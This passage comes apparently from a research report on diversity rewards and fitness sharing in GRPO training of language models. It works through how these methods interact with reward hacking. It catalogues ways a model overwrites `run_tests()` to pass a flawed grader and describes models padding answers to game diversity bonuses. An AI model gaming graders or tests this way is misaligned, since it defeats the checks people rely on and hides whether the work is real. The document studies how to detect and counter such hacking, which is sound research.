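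An embedding model turns a text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The distance between two answers is then one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. How a method combines these distances matters, because averaging them can give two tight clusters a higher score than four distinct answers. If two of four answers point one way and the other two point the opposite way, four of the six pairs have a distance of 2 and the other two have a distance of 0, so the average is 1.33. If all four vectors are at right angles to each other, every distance is 1, so the average is also 1.

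Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, observed this preference when they trained a model to recommend a city to visit. With average distance as the diversity score, 85 of 100 recommendations were for New Orleans or Asheville. Their method, DQO, uses the determinant of the matrix of dot products, which is the squared volume that the vectors span. This determinant is 0 for the two opposite clusters and 1 for the four vectors at right angles. DQO adds the identity matrix before taking the determinant, which changes these values to 5 and 16. A model trained this way recommended 11 different cities. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) instead avoids the clusters by rewarding each answer for its distance from its nearest neighbor.

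Computing embeddings adds little training time. With groups of four, DQO took 36.2 seconds per training step on mathematics, compared with 36.8 for plain GRPO, and 22.5 seconds on story writing, compared with 21.0.

But embedding distances don't necessarily separate exploits from honest solutions. A sorting program and the same program with a two-line `run_tests()` exploit added are almost the same text, so their embeddings are probably close. Two honest programs that use different algorithms may be much farther apart.

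### Structure and strategy

A parser can turn a program into a syntax tree, which records its functions, loops and calls but leaves out comments and spacing. *ELITEREPLAY* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026) identifies strategies this way for database queries. For example, a query that joins two tables counts as different from one that filters through a nested subquery. The method always classifies a given query the same way. Moussa and colleagues expect it to be harder to apply where solutions have no formal structure, as in much mathematical reasoning.

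Comparing whole syntax trees is too sensitive for exploits because it separates variants of the same exploit. For example, a `run_tests()` that contains only `pass` has a different tree from one that prints values. Checking only whether the program defines a function with that name groups the two together.

A judge model can group answers by approach even when they have no formal structure. Hu, Wang and colleagues give a judge the problem and all eight rollouts in one query. The judge comes from the same family as the policy but is larger, with 72 billion parameters for a 7-billion-parameter policy. It outputs a prose explanation of which solutions belong together, and two further queries to another model convert the explanation into a list of labels. The main query may contain about 33,000 tokens when rollouts can be up to 4,096 tokens long, and about 164,000 when they can be up to 20,480.

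The judge is instructed to separate solutions only when their overall strategies are completely distinct. That works well for mathematics, but in coding the judge might group honest sorting programs with one that sorts correctly and also overwrites the tests. To prevent this, the prompt would need an explicit question about interference with the grader. The judge also groups each problem's rollouts separately, so its labels don't carry over from one problem to the next. Hu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can misplace solutions when strategies overlap.

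### What the program does

The environment has to run each program anyway, so it can record what changes. For the `run_tests()` exploit, a simple check is enough:

```python
original = run_tests
exec(answer, globals())
replaced = run_tests is not original
```

The first line saves a reference to the environment's function, the second runs the model's code, and the third checks whether the name still refers to the same function. This check also catches a replacement made by assignment, which searching the syntax tree for a definition would miss. A real environment would have to keep the saved reference where the model can't access it.

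This check would not catch code that alters the original function in place, hardcodes the expected outputs or copies a fix from the repository's history. Each of these needs its own check, such as comparing the function's contents, running the code on new inputs or logging the files the program reads. Execution behavior is the most direct way to separate known exploits from honest work, but someone has to anticipate each exploit first.

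### Counting niches

The LeetCode experiments show how much the choice of descriptor can matter. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, who built the environment, list six ways in which the model wrote its own `run_tests()`:

- leaving the function empty, with a bare `return` or `pass`
- hardcoding answers to a few test cases and checking only those
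- writing wrong tests that match its own wrong solution
- printing values without checking them
- defining a comparison function that raises no error on a mismatch
- checking only the simple examples from the problem statement

Suppose a diversity technique gives every niche an equal share of the rollouts, and honest work fills one niche. If the descriptor puts each of the six exploit variants in its own niche, honest work gets one seventh of the rollouts, or about two in a group of 16, but if it merges the variants into one niche, honest work gets half, or eight. In general, with H honest niches and E exploit niches, the honest share is H/(H + E).

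| Honest niches | Exploit niches | Honest share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 14% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 6 | 33% |
| 3 | 1 | 75% |

Honest work gets a larger share if it is split by algorithm, and a smaller one if exploits are split. A general measure of wording or structure is likely to split both, which favors exploits because new variants of them are easy to produce. Any `run_tests()` that raises no error is enough, whereas another honest niche requires a different approach to the problem. These shares assume that the technique ignores how often each niche passes. Honest work may get less if the technique works through the proxy reward.

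Checking whether an answer replaces `run_tests()` puts all six variants in one niche and requires no trusted tests. All other answers go into a second niche, which includes honest successes, honest failures and any other kind of exploit. Answers that solve the problem but also overwrite the tests go into the exploit niche. They made up 14% of the trained model's answers in the experiment described earlier.

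A descriptor like this is close to a monitor, but its task is easier because it only has to tell two kinds of solution apart, not decide which is honest. Its mistakes may also do less damage, since an honest rollout in the wrong niche still competes for reward there, while a monitor might penalize it.

### The sharing radius

A measure that only gives distances needs a rule for how close two solutions must be to count as similar. Fitness sharing uses a sharing radius for this. *What can phylogenetic metrics tell us about useful diversity in evolutionary algorithms?* (2021) traces the technique to work by David Goldberg and a colleague in 1987 and calls it one of the earliest ways to maintain diversity. *Investigating the effects Diversity Mechanisms have on Evolutionary Algorithms in Dynamic Environments* (2016) gives the usual formula:

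$$f'_i = \frac{f_i}{\sum_j \mathrm{sh}(d_{ij})}, \qquad \mathrm{sh}(d) = \begin{cases} 1 - (d/\sigma_{\text{share}})^{\alpha} & \text{if } d \le \sigma_{\text{share}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here f_i is the fitness of solution i, d_ij is its distance from solution j, σ_share is the radius, and α, usually 1, sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Suppose a solution with a reward of 1 has two neighbors at distance 0.1 and one at 0.5. With a radius of 0.4, the solution itself adds 1 to the sum and each near neighbor adds 0.75, so the sum is 2.5 and the shared reward is 0.40. With a radius of 1, the sum is 3.3 and the shared reward falls to 0.30. With a radius of 0.05, no neighbors are within the radius, so the solution keeps its full reward.

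If the distant solution is honest and the others are exploits, the honest solution shares its reward with the exploits under the widest radius, while each exploit counts as a separate niche under the narrowest radius.

A good radius is hard to choose in advance. *Evolutionary Multimodal Optimization* (2015) says the formula needs careful adjustment because it ties fitness to distance, although the two are supposed to be independent. *An Evolutionary Algorithm with Advanced Goal and Priority Specification for Multi-objective Optimization* (2011) notes that the right radius depends on the landscape, which is usually unknown. It also describes Miller and Shaw's 1996 method, which locates peaks during the search but assumes they are at least two radii apart.

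On test problems, researchers can choose a radius that meets this condition. *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* analyzes a problem on strings of n bits with peaks at all zeros and all ones. The peaks are n apart, and the radius is n/2. A language model's exploits can violate the condition badly, because adding two lines can turn a genuine solution into an exploit.

Changing how distance is measured can help more than choosing a better niche radius. Evolutionary researchers distinguish the genotype, the encoded solution, from the phenotype, the trait it produces. *On the Runtime Analysis of the Clearing Diversity-Preserving Mechanism* studies clearing, a stricter relative of fitness sharing that preserves the fitness of each niche's winners and sets the other members' fitness to zero. It shows that small niches work with phenotypic distance but are ineffective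 with genotypic distance. For 20-bit strings whose phenotype is the number of ones, the smallest phenotypic niche around a string with ten ones covers all 184,756 strings with ten ones, while the smallest genotypic niche covers only the string itself.

When a language model writes a program, the program's text is comparable to a genotype and what it does to the tests to a phenotype. A text radius small enough to separate an honest program from a version with a two-line exploit would also separate many honest programs that differ only in wording. A measure based on behavior avoids this problem.

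Comparing all pairs can also take a lot of computation. A group of 16 has 120 pairs, and a batch of 256 has 32,640. *Inheritance-Based Diversity Measures for Explicit Convergence Control in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) suggests estimating a solution's average distance from a random subset of the population. The savings are small with embeddings but would matter if a judge model had to compare every pair.

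### Hand-designed and learned descriptors

In evolutionary computation, the designer has traditionally chosen the descriptor. Novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley introduced in 2008 and described more fully in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. In their maze experiments, the descriptor was a simulated robot's final position. Mouret and Clune's *Illuminating Search Spaces by Mapping Elites* (2015) introduced MAP-Elites, which divides a space of chosen features into cells and keeps the best solution in each. Such descriptors take little compute and are easy to inspect. Someone who knows about the `run_tests()` loophole can use one check to count all its variants as the same solution, but that check does not cover a loophole nobody has noticed.

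A learned descriptor might find groups that the designer didn't expect. In ELITEREPLAY, for instance, a language model proposes the categories after reading solutions that passed verification. If the grader is flawed, those solutions could include exploits, and the model might list each exploit as another valid approach.

*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) instead clusters a model's internal representations. Some structure related to exploits appeared without behavior labels, and adding labels made it clearer. With labels for hacking, one broad group contained both the reasoning behind an exploit and the code that carried it out. On 553 held-out responses, the selected groups captured 98.5% of the tokens labeled as hacking (recall), and 81.1% of the labeled tokens in those groups were hacking tokens (precision). Adding labels for the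 type of exploit raised precision to 87.1% but lowered recall to 96.9%.

The broad grouping is more useful here because it keeps variants of an exploit together. But it required labels, so someone still has to recognize exploits first.

### How models game diversity measures

When the reward includes a diversity score, the model can exploit that score too. Chen and colleagues trained a model on grade-school mathematics with a reward for the right final answer and a bonus for diversity. The model learned to answer correctly and then add irrelevant text. In one example, it worked out that Gretchen had 110 coins, then went on to an unrelated problem about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5. The grader checked only the final answer, but the diversity bonus was based on an embedding of the whole response, so the extra text earned a bonus without reducing the reward for correctness.

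To fix this, Chen and colleagues multiplied the diversity term by the response's similarity to the prompt, so that off-topic text would earn less. The model then added text that resembled the prompt. For example, after correctly answering a question about Bobby's lunch breaks, it invented and solved a problem about walking Bobby's dog.

The gaming stopped when Chen and colleagues replaced the answer check with a reward model that scored the entire response. They list the need for a suitable reward model as a limitation. In code, unused functions could do the same as the extra text, since they change the wording, the embedding and the syntax tree but not what the program does.

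*Forty Shades of Blue* reports other tricks, including long-winded answers and switching between languages. It uses penalties for length, language and format, and gives a diversity bonus only to answers that a reward model scores above a threshold based on five answers from the untrained model. A version trained on diversity alone had the highest diversity scores but the lowest accuracy, which collapsed entirely when the model was prompted to give diverse answers.

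### DIVER's safeguards and the meaning of "correct"

DIVER restricts its diversity bonus in three ways. It clips the bonus at a fixed maximum, lowers the bonus's weight as training proceeds, and gives the bonus only to correct answers. Without the gradual change in weight, the reward is

$$r'_i = r_i + \lambda\,\min(d_i, d_{\max})\,\mathbb{1}[\text{answer } i \text{ is correct}]$$

where d_i is the answer's diversity, d_max is the maximum and λ is the weight.

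Hu, Zhang and colleagues tested the last restriction, which gives the bonus only to correct answers, against giving it to all answers or only to wrong ones. Only the version restricted to correct answers worked. In the other two, answers grew much longer, because longer answers were more diverse, and test accuracy fell sharply. A length penalty stopped the growth but left accuracy poor.

The paper also offers a theorem that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged for any constant λ, even without these restrictions. In its derivation, however, an answer's total bonus is its diversity score times a discount factor, and that score differs between answers. With λ = 2 and no discount, a wrong answer with a diversity of 0.9 would earn 1.8, more than the 1.2 for a correct answer with a diversity of 0.1. In practice, therefore, it is the restrictions that keep wrong answers from earning more than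 correct ones.

With a flawed grader, every exploit that passes counts as correct and qualifies for the bonus. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group pass by overwriting the tests. Seven have a diversity of 0.4, and one, which uses an unusual trick, has 0.8. Plain GRPO would give them all an advantage of zero. With the bonus, the unusual exploit gets +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38.

Lowering λ doesn't help in such a group. Because all the base rewards are equal, λ cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation:

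$$A_i = \frac{\lambda(b_i - \bar b)}{\lambda\,\sigma_b} = \frac{b_i - \bar b}{\sigma_b}$$

Here b_i is the clipped diversity score, and b̄ and σ_b are its mean and standard deviation in the group. The advantages stay the same as λ decreases, until it reaches zero or becomes so small that the constant added to the standard deviation matters. Clipping would help only if it removed the differences between the scores. With a maximum of 0.4, all eight advantages would return to zero, as in plain GRPO.

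If one of the eight rollouts is an honest attempt that fails, it gets no bonus, even though it may be the most unusual answer in the group. The bonuses for the exploits also raise the group's mean reward, so the honest attempt falls further below it. Giving failed attempts a bonus too would reward the honest attempt, but would bring back the incentive to write long, wrong answers.

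## Rewarding rare solutions within a group

Once a descriptor has sorted a group's rollouts into niches, the training program can lower the reward of rollouts in crowded niches. Rewards then differ even when every rollout passes, so a group in which almost every rollout uses an exploit can produce an update again. This depends on where in the GRPO calculation the program applies the correction, and the way it measures crowding affects how far honest solutions recover.

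### Fitness sharing and clearing

Sareni and Krähenbühl (1998), in *Fitness Sharing and Niching Methods Revisited*, trace sharing to John Holland, a founder of genetic algorithms. They credit its improved form to Goldberg and Richardson (1987), in *Genetic Algorithms with Sharing for Multimodal Function Optimization*. When niches have sharp boundaries, the general formula given earlier reduces to

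$$f'_i = \frac{f_i}{n_k}$$

where n_k is the number of candidates in the niche that contains candidate i. Selection favors the niche that pays most per member. As that niche grows, each member's share shrinks, and the population settles when all niches pay the same:

$$\frac{f_1}{n_1} = \frac{f_2}{n_2} = \dots \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{n_k}{N} = \frac{f_k}{\sum_j f_j}$$

Here f_k is the fitness of a candidate in niche k and N is the population size. At equilibrium, a niche's size is therefore proportional to its fitness. One of Sareni and Krähenbühl's test functions has five peaks with heights of about 1.00, 0.95, 0.77, 0.50 and 0.25. A population of 100 should settle with roughly 29, 27, 22, 14 and 7 candidates on these peaks, whereas a simple genetic algorithm would converge on one peak.

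Real populations only approximate this. Oliveto, Sudholt and Zarges (2019), in *On the benefits and risks of using fitness sharing for multimodal optimisation*, studied the two-peak problem on bit strings described earlier. With one new candidate per generation, a population of two could miss one peak, while a population of three or more always found both in a reasonable expected time. Creating many candidates at once was risky because, if several landed near the same peak, they shared fitness with each other and selection could then delete every candidate there. In their experiments, the algorithm almost always failed when it created at least as many new candidates as it kept.

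In GRPO, an overcrowded niche should shrink rather than vanish, because each update shifts probabilities a little instead of deleting candidates. This should hold even though GRPO replaces its whole group at every step, which looks risky. A high learning rate could bring back some of that risk.

Clearing is stricter than sharing because only the winners of each niche keep their fitness. *A New Selection Operator Dedicated to Speciation* (Pétrowski, 1997) describes a procedure that starts with the fittest candidate, clears the fitness of all others within a fixed radius, and repeats this with the best remaining candidate. A niche with a capacity above one can have several winners, but clearing has no effect if the capacity equals the population size. Pétrowski got the best results with a capacity of one.

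### Eight passing rollouts, one of them honest

Suppose all eight rollouts in a group pass, seven by overwriting `run_tests()` and one by solving the problem. Plain GRPO gives each of them an advantage of zero. Sharing divides each exploit's reward by seven and leaves the honest solution's reward at 1:

$$\bar r = \frac{7 \cdot \tfrac{1}{7} + 1}{8} = 0.25, \qquad A_{\text{exploit}} = \tfrac{1}{7} - 0.25 \approx -0.11, \qquad A_{\text{honest}} = 1 - 0.25 = +0.75$$

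The seven exploits together lose 0.75, which is what the honest solution gains. Other splits of eight passing rollouts give the following advantages.

| Exploits | Honest solutions | Advantage of each exploit | Advantage of each honest solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 | none present |
| 7 | 1 | −0.11 | +0.75 |
| 6 | 2 | −0.08 | +0.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | +0.25 | −0.08 |
| 1 | 7 | +0.75 | −0.11 |

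When all eight rollouts are exploits from the same niche, each gets a reward of 1/8, which is also the group mean, so the signal is zero again. Sharing must therefore start while the policy still samples honest successes. If honest attempts pass 20% of the time and exploits make up half of all rollouts, a group of eight has a 57% chance of containing at least one honest success. That chance falls to 11% when exploits make up 93% of rollouts, and to 1.6% when they make up 99%.

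The effect in the table also works in reverse. Sharing protects whichever niche is small, so it would reward a lone exploit among seven honest solutions just as strongly.

Clearing gives the same result on average in the seven-to-one group. All the exploits have the same reward, so the program picks a winner at random. That exploit and the honest solution each get +0.75, and the other six exploits get −0.25. The exploits' advantages again sum to −0.75, but the update is noisier because it reinforces one arbitrary exploit and suppresses six similar ones. In a group of eight exploits, clearing gives the random winner +0.88 and the others −0.13, so the update contains only noise.

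### Honest attempts that fail

Sharing cannot reward a failed attempt, because zero divided by any number is zero, but it can reduce the penalty. Suppose seven exploits pass and one honest attempt fails. Without sharing, the mean reward is 0.875 and the failure gets an advantage of −0.875. With sharing, each exploit gets a reward of 1/7, the mean is 0.125, and the failure's advantage is −0.125.

These figures leave out the division by σ, and that division removes the benefit. When a group contains only two different rewards, the normalized advantages depend on how many rollouts have each reward, not on how far apart the rewards are. The failed honest attempt therefore gets −2.65 with or without sharing, while a lone honest success gets +2.65.

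This affects whether a rare honest strategy can spread. Let p be the probability that an honest attempt passes when the other seven rollouts are exploits that pass. Its expected advantage with sharing is

$$0.75\,p - 0.125\,(1-p) \quad \text{without division by } \sigma, \qquad 2.65\,p - 2.65\,(1-p) \quad \text{with it.}$$

The first expression is positive when p is above 1/7, or about 14%, and the second only when p is above 50%. At p = 20%, the expected advantage is +0.05 without the division and −1.59 with it, compared with −2.12 for plain GRPO with the division. So in standard GRPO, sharing slows but doesn't reverse the decline of a rare honest strategy that usually fails.

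Without the division, the threshold for a group of K rollouts is 1/(K−1), or 6.7% for K = 16. Honest attempts on very hard problems may pass less often than that. Larger groups lower the threshold and are more likely to contain a rare honest solution, so a designer who adds sharing has two reasons to use them.

### Correcting the advantage or the reward

The calculations so far change the reward before GRPO subtracts the group mean. Some methods apply their correction afterward, which has a different effect on groups where every rollout passes.

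*Rewarding the Rare* does this with the clusters that its judge model finds. It computes the ordinary GRPO advantage and multiplies it by a weight based on the size f_i of the cluster:

$$A'_i = \frac{1}{f_i^{\alpha}} \cdot \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

With α = 0 this is plain GRPO, and with α = 1 it divides the advantage by the full cluster size. If every solution in a group passes, the ordinary advantage is zero and stays zero under any weight.

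UCPO, the method that Lochab and colleagues derive from their collapse theorem, has the same limitation. It takes the total advantage of the n accepted rollouts, nA⁺, and redistributes it:

$$A'_i = n A^+ w_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{1-\tau}{n} + \tau\,\frac{1/\hat q_i}{\sum_j 1/\hat q_j}$$

Here q̂_i is the policy's probability of rollout i relative to the other accepted rollouts, and τ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose four accepted rollouts have relative probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10%. With τ = 0.5, UCPO multiplies their advantages by 0.74, 0.82, 0.98 and 1.46. The multipliers average 1, so the total advantage of the accepted rollouts does not change. In an all-pass group, this total is zero.

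UCPO takes little extra compute because it needs no judge or embedding, but it also doesn't explicitly group solutions into niches. An exploit with unusual comments can therefore have a low probability and get a larger weight, even if it uses the most common trick.

The insertion point also matters in mixed groups. Suppose six exploits and one honest attempt pass, another honest attempt fails, and the descriptor puts both honest attempts in one niche. The table shows the advantages after division by σ.

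| Correction | Each exploit | Honest success | Honest failure | Total for honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.38 | +0.38 | −2.65 | −2.27 |
| Advantage divided by cluster size | +0.06 | +0.19 | −1.32 | −1.13 |
| Reward divided by all niche members | −0.16 | +2.40 | −1.44 | +0.96 |
| Reward divided by passing niche members | −0.29 | +2.60 | −0.87 | +1.73 |

Dividing the advantage by cluster size halves the loss for honest attempts but leaves exploits with a positive advantage, whereas dividing the reward makes the exploits' advantage negative. UCPO could not give honest attempts a positive total advantage here either, because the seven passing rollouts have a combined advantage of 2.65, and the honest failure would cancel this out even if the honest success received all of it.

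### Methods that change the reward

DRA-GRPO comes closest to classical fitness sharing. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DRA-GRPO*, divide each reward by the rollout's total similarity to the group, including itself:

$$r'_i = \frac{r_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{ij}}$$

The similarity s_ij is the cosine between two embeddings. If exploits had a similarity of 1 to each other and 0 to the honest solution, the rewards would again be 1/7 for each exploit and 1 for the honest solution. But two programs for the same problem usually have similar embeddings. Suppose the exploits have a similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.90 to the honest solution. Each exploit then gets a reward of 0.132 and the honest solution gets 0.137, so their advantages before division by σ are about −0.0007 and +0.005.

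Dividing by σ enlarges these differences to −0.38 and +2.65, the same values as if the niches were perfectly separate. It also enlarges errors, so if one exploit is slightly farther from the rest than the honest solution is, for example because of its wording, that exploit gets the largest advantage.

*Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula but replaces the cosine with a Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped function that falls toward zero as distance grows. The kernel's width is adjustable. If the kernel is very narrow, each rollout's count includes only itself, so it keeps its full reward. If the kernel is very wide, all rewards shrink by the same factor, which then cancels when GRPO divides by σ. The method therefore affects learning only at intermediate widths.

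*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents DARLING, which multiplies each response's reward by a diversity score. The score is the fraction of the other responses in the group that a trained classifier labels as different in meaning. In the seven-to-one group, each exploit differs from one of the seven other responses and the honest solution differs from all seven, so their rewards are again 1/7 and 1. DARLING also drops the division by σ, because Li and colleagues found that dividing by σ amplifies noise in fine-grained rewards.

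Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, subtract a penalty for frequency instead. Their method, GAPO, assumes a known list of L valid outputs:

$$r'_i = \begin{cases} 1 - (f_i - 1/L) & \text{if output } i \text{ is valid} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The frequency f_i is the share of valid outputs in the group that equal output i. If "exploit" and "honest" were the two valid outputs, the seven exploits would get 0.63 each and the one honest solution would get 1.38. Even the most common valid output earns at least 1/L, which is always more than an invalid output earns. Programs don't come with a list of valid outputs, so using GAPO for code would require a descriptor to supply the categories.

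*DSDR* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus much like DIVER's to the reward of correct rollouts only. It averages embedding distance and equational diversity, caps the result, and weights it by λ. As in DIVER, λ cancels when every rollout in a group is correct. Wan and colleagues designed the bonus partly to restore a signal when many rollouts are correct.

DSDR also has a second component, which encourages the policy to stay uncertain about individual tokens in correct rollouts. It puts more weight on the more distinctive ones:

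$$w_i = \frac{\exp(\tau\,\bar d_i)}{\sum_{j \in \text{correct}} \exp(\tau\,\bar d_j)}$$

Here d̄_i is the capped diversity score, and τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the most distinctive rollouts. If the grader is flawed, the two components could give an unusual exploit a larger reward and lead the policy to explore more variations of it.

The table shows the advantages in the seven-to-one group before division by σ, assuming a descriptor that separates exploits and honest solutions perfectly.

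| Method | What it changes | Each exploit | Honest solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rewarding the Rare* | Advantage | 0 | 0 |
| UCPO | Advantage | 0 | 0 |
| DRA-GRPO | Reward | −0.11 | +0.75 |
| DARLING | Reward | −0.11 | +0.75 |
| GAPO | Reward | −0.09 | +0.66 |
| DSDR | Reward | negative, depending on λ and the cap | positive, depending on λ and the cap |

### Long-run shares of exploits and honest attempts

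Sharing brings a successful exploit into balance with other solutions instead of eliminating it. The balance point depends on how the program counts niche members. Suppose exploits pass 95% of the time and honest attempts 20%, and let x be the share of rollouts that are exploits. Plain GRPO would drive x toward 1.

If the program divides by all members of a niche, including failures, an exploit's expected reward in a large group is 0.95/(Kx), and an honest attempt's is 0.20/(K(1−x)). The shares stop changing when the two are equal:

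$$\frac{0.95}{Kx} = \frac{0.20}{K(1-x)} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{x}{1-x} = 4.75 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \approx 0.83$$

The policy settles at about 83% exploits and 17% honest attempts, as the classical rule predicts. DARLING's diversity score leads to the same balance when there are two niches, because an exploit then earns 0.95(1−x) and an honest attempt earns 0.20x, where x is the share of exploits.

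If the program divides only by the passing members, the success rates cancel. About 0.95Kx exploits pass, and each gets 1/(0.95Kx). An exploit passes with probability 0.95, so its expected reward is

$$0.95 \cdot \frac{1}{0.95\,Kx} = \frac{1}{Kx}$$

By the same calculation, an honest attempt's expected reward is 1/(K(1−x)). The two expected rewards are equal at x = 0.5, so half of the rollouts are honest attempts even though they pass far less often. Pétrowski tried a similar idea with clearing, giving the winner of every niche the same number of offspring regardless of fitness. This reduced premature convergence in the tests.

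In smaller groups, the honest niche sometimes has no passing member, so its reward is not given out. The exploit shares below account for this.

| Reward divided by | K = 8 | K = 16 | Very large K |
|---|---|---|---|
| All niche members | 88% | 83% | 83% |
| Passing niche members | 75% | 57% | 50% |

These results assume that the descriptor makes no mistakes and finds exactly two niches, that the pass rates stay fixed, and that changes to one niche don't affect the other through shared weights. The calculation also leaves out the division by σ and compares expected rewards directly, ignoring the distortion that Gao and colleagues show the group baseline adds to such rewards.

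The number of niches matters most. If the descriptor splits the exploit into six niches that each pass 95% of the time, dividing by passing members leaves honest attempts with 14%, as calculated earlier, while dividing by all members leaves them with about 3%.

Shekhawat and colleagues tested whether gradient training reaches such a balance. Their policy moved a point across a square with four equally high reward peaks. GRPO put all of its final positions near one peak. With density scaling, the shares near the four peaks were 25.4, 25.2, 25.8 and 23.6%, close to the ideal 25% each. The average reward was 6.96 with GRPO and 4.59 with density scaling, because GRPO stayed close to the top of its peak while the other policy also covered the slopes. This task was much easier than separating exploits from legitimate programs, because position was a reliable descriptor and every peak gave the same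 reward.

### Sharing while the exploit is still rare

Starting early keeps honest solutions in the sample, but it may also help the exploit spread. In an earlier example, a group of 16 contained one exploit that passed and 15 honest attempts, three of which solved the problem. The advantages before division by σ are as follows.

| Correction | Exploit | Each honest success | Each honest failure |
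|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.75 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Reward divided by passing niche members | +0.88 | +0.21 | −0.13 |
| Reward divided by all niche members | +0.93 | −0.01 | −0.08 |

Sharing gives the exploit a larger advantage because it is alone in its niche, while the honest successes split their reward. Dividing by all members is especially harmful because the 12 failures reduce the reward of the three successes enough to make their advantage slightly negative. After division by σ, the exploit's advantage rises from +1.73 to +3.36 or +3.85. Sharing could therefore make the takeover happen sooner, although it would also keep the exploit from filling every group.

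A designer could reduce this risk by splitting honest work into several niches, for example by algorithm, so that each honest success shares reward with fewer others. The designer could also turn sharing on only when the exploit is more common than its expected long-run level, since sharing then makes it less common. This second option requires already being able to identify the exploit in the logs.

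### Experiments on diversity among correct answers

The experiments on these methods mostly test whether a model finds more correct or more varied answers. None of those described below used a grader with a known exploit or measured how often the model cheated, so their results on variety among correct answers are not evidence about resistance to exploits.

Several papers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that always repeats one approach may do well at pass@1 but gain little from further attempts. A high pass@k can indicate variety, but it also rises when the model becomes more accurate.

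Hu, Wang and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using eight rollouts per problem. The training data included 8,523 mathematics problems, 7,000 physics problems and 3,000 medical cases. They summarized pass@k as the average height of its curve from k = 1 to a maximum k. The results for Qwen2.5-7B with a maximum k of 256 were as follows.

| Test | Before training | Plain GRPO | *Rewarding the Rare* |
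|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.302 | 0.273 | 0.335 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (mathematics part) | 0.291 | 0.273 | 0.291 |
| Physics | 0.322 | 0.304 | 0.347 |
| Medicine | 0.682 | 0.686 | 0.690 |

GRPO lowered the score on three of the four tests, which fits the idea that it narrows the range of solutions. The method in *Rewarding the Rare* more than made up for the loss on AIME and physics, but only restored the original score on Humanity's Last Exam. With Qwen3-8B, it also beat two other methods for preserving exploration, though by small margins. On Humanity's Last Exam with a maximum of 128, it scored 0.264, compared with 0.261 for the better of the two.

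Lochab and colleagues trained three models on about 10,000 competition problems and averaged the results over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | pass@1, GRPO | pass@1, UCPO | pass@64, GRPO | pass@64, UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

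UCPO improved pass@64 by between 3.5 and 4.8 percentage points. The smallest model lost about two points at pass@1, while the others barely changed. Lochab and colleagues also measured equational diversity among the correct answers to each problem. It averaged 0.182 with GRPO, 0.215 with UCPO, and 0.154 with an entropy reward. The drop with the entropy reward is further evidence that uncertainty about tokens is a poor proxy for variety in solutions.

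Wan and colleagues report that DSDR consistently improves accuracy and pass@k on several reasoning benchmarks. The method changes both the reward and the token-level objective, so the overall gain alone doesn't show how much the diversity bonus contributes.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested DRA-GRPO on 7,000 mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Adding DRA to GRPO raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 54.8 to 56.7%, and adding it to Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by σ, raised accuracy from 56.0 to 58.2%. With Qwen3-4B, the gains were 0.9 and 0.8 percentage points. Some of the larger improvements come from very few problems. For example, the increase from 30.0 to 36.7% on AIME 2024 is two more correct answers out of 30.

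These results measure accuracy with one attempt per problem, so they don't show directly whether the model used more strategies. The two solutions that Chen, Zhu and colleagues give as an example of different solutions also differ largely in style. One is written as thinking aloud, with self-corrections, while the other defines its notation and ends with a check of the result. If an embedding captures such differences, the model might be rewarded for a new way of writing rather than a new method.

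Each training step took about 90 seconds instead of 84, and the full 500-step run cost an estimated $55.

GAPO's experiments measure diversity most directly, but on much simpler tasks. Anschel and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to pick an item from a list, then tested them on new lists of eight items. The trained models chose almost uniformly, whereas the untrained ones strongly preferred certain items. Training also increased diversity on questions without a list. When asked 500 times to name something from a category, such as a city, the 32-billion-parameter model gave an average of 147 different answers, up from 24 before training.

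Its results on standard benchmarks were mixed. Accuracy on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, rose from 55.5% to 57.9%, while accuracy on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro fell from 67.5% to 65.6%. On grade-school mathematics, the score fell from 83.5% to 77.2% under strict matching of the answer format but rose from 86.5% to 90.5% under more flexible matching.

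## Correcting the bias that the group baseline adds

A diversity bonus intentionally changes the training objective, so that the best policy gives up some passes for more kinds of answer. GRPO adds a second, unintended change. Subtracting the group mean leaves the objective unchanged only when each reward depends on a single rollout, and a diversity bonus makes every reward depend on the whole group. Gao and colleagues derived the objective that the update then optimizes in November 2026. When groups are small, the bonus can disappear from that objective altogether.

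### Why the group mean stops being neutral

The policy gradient multiplies each rollout's advantage by ∇log π(y), the direction in weight space that makes answer y more likely. Subtracting a baseline b changes nothing on average if b doesn't depend on y. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a short proof:

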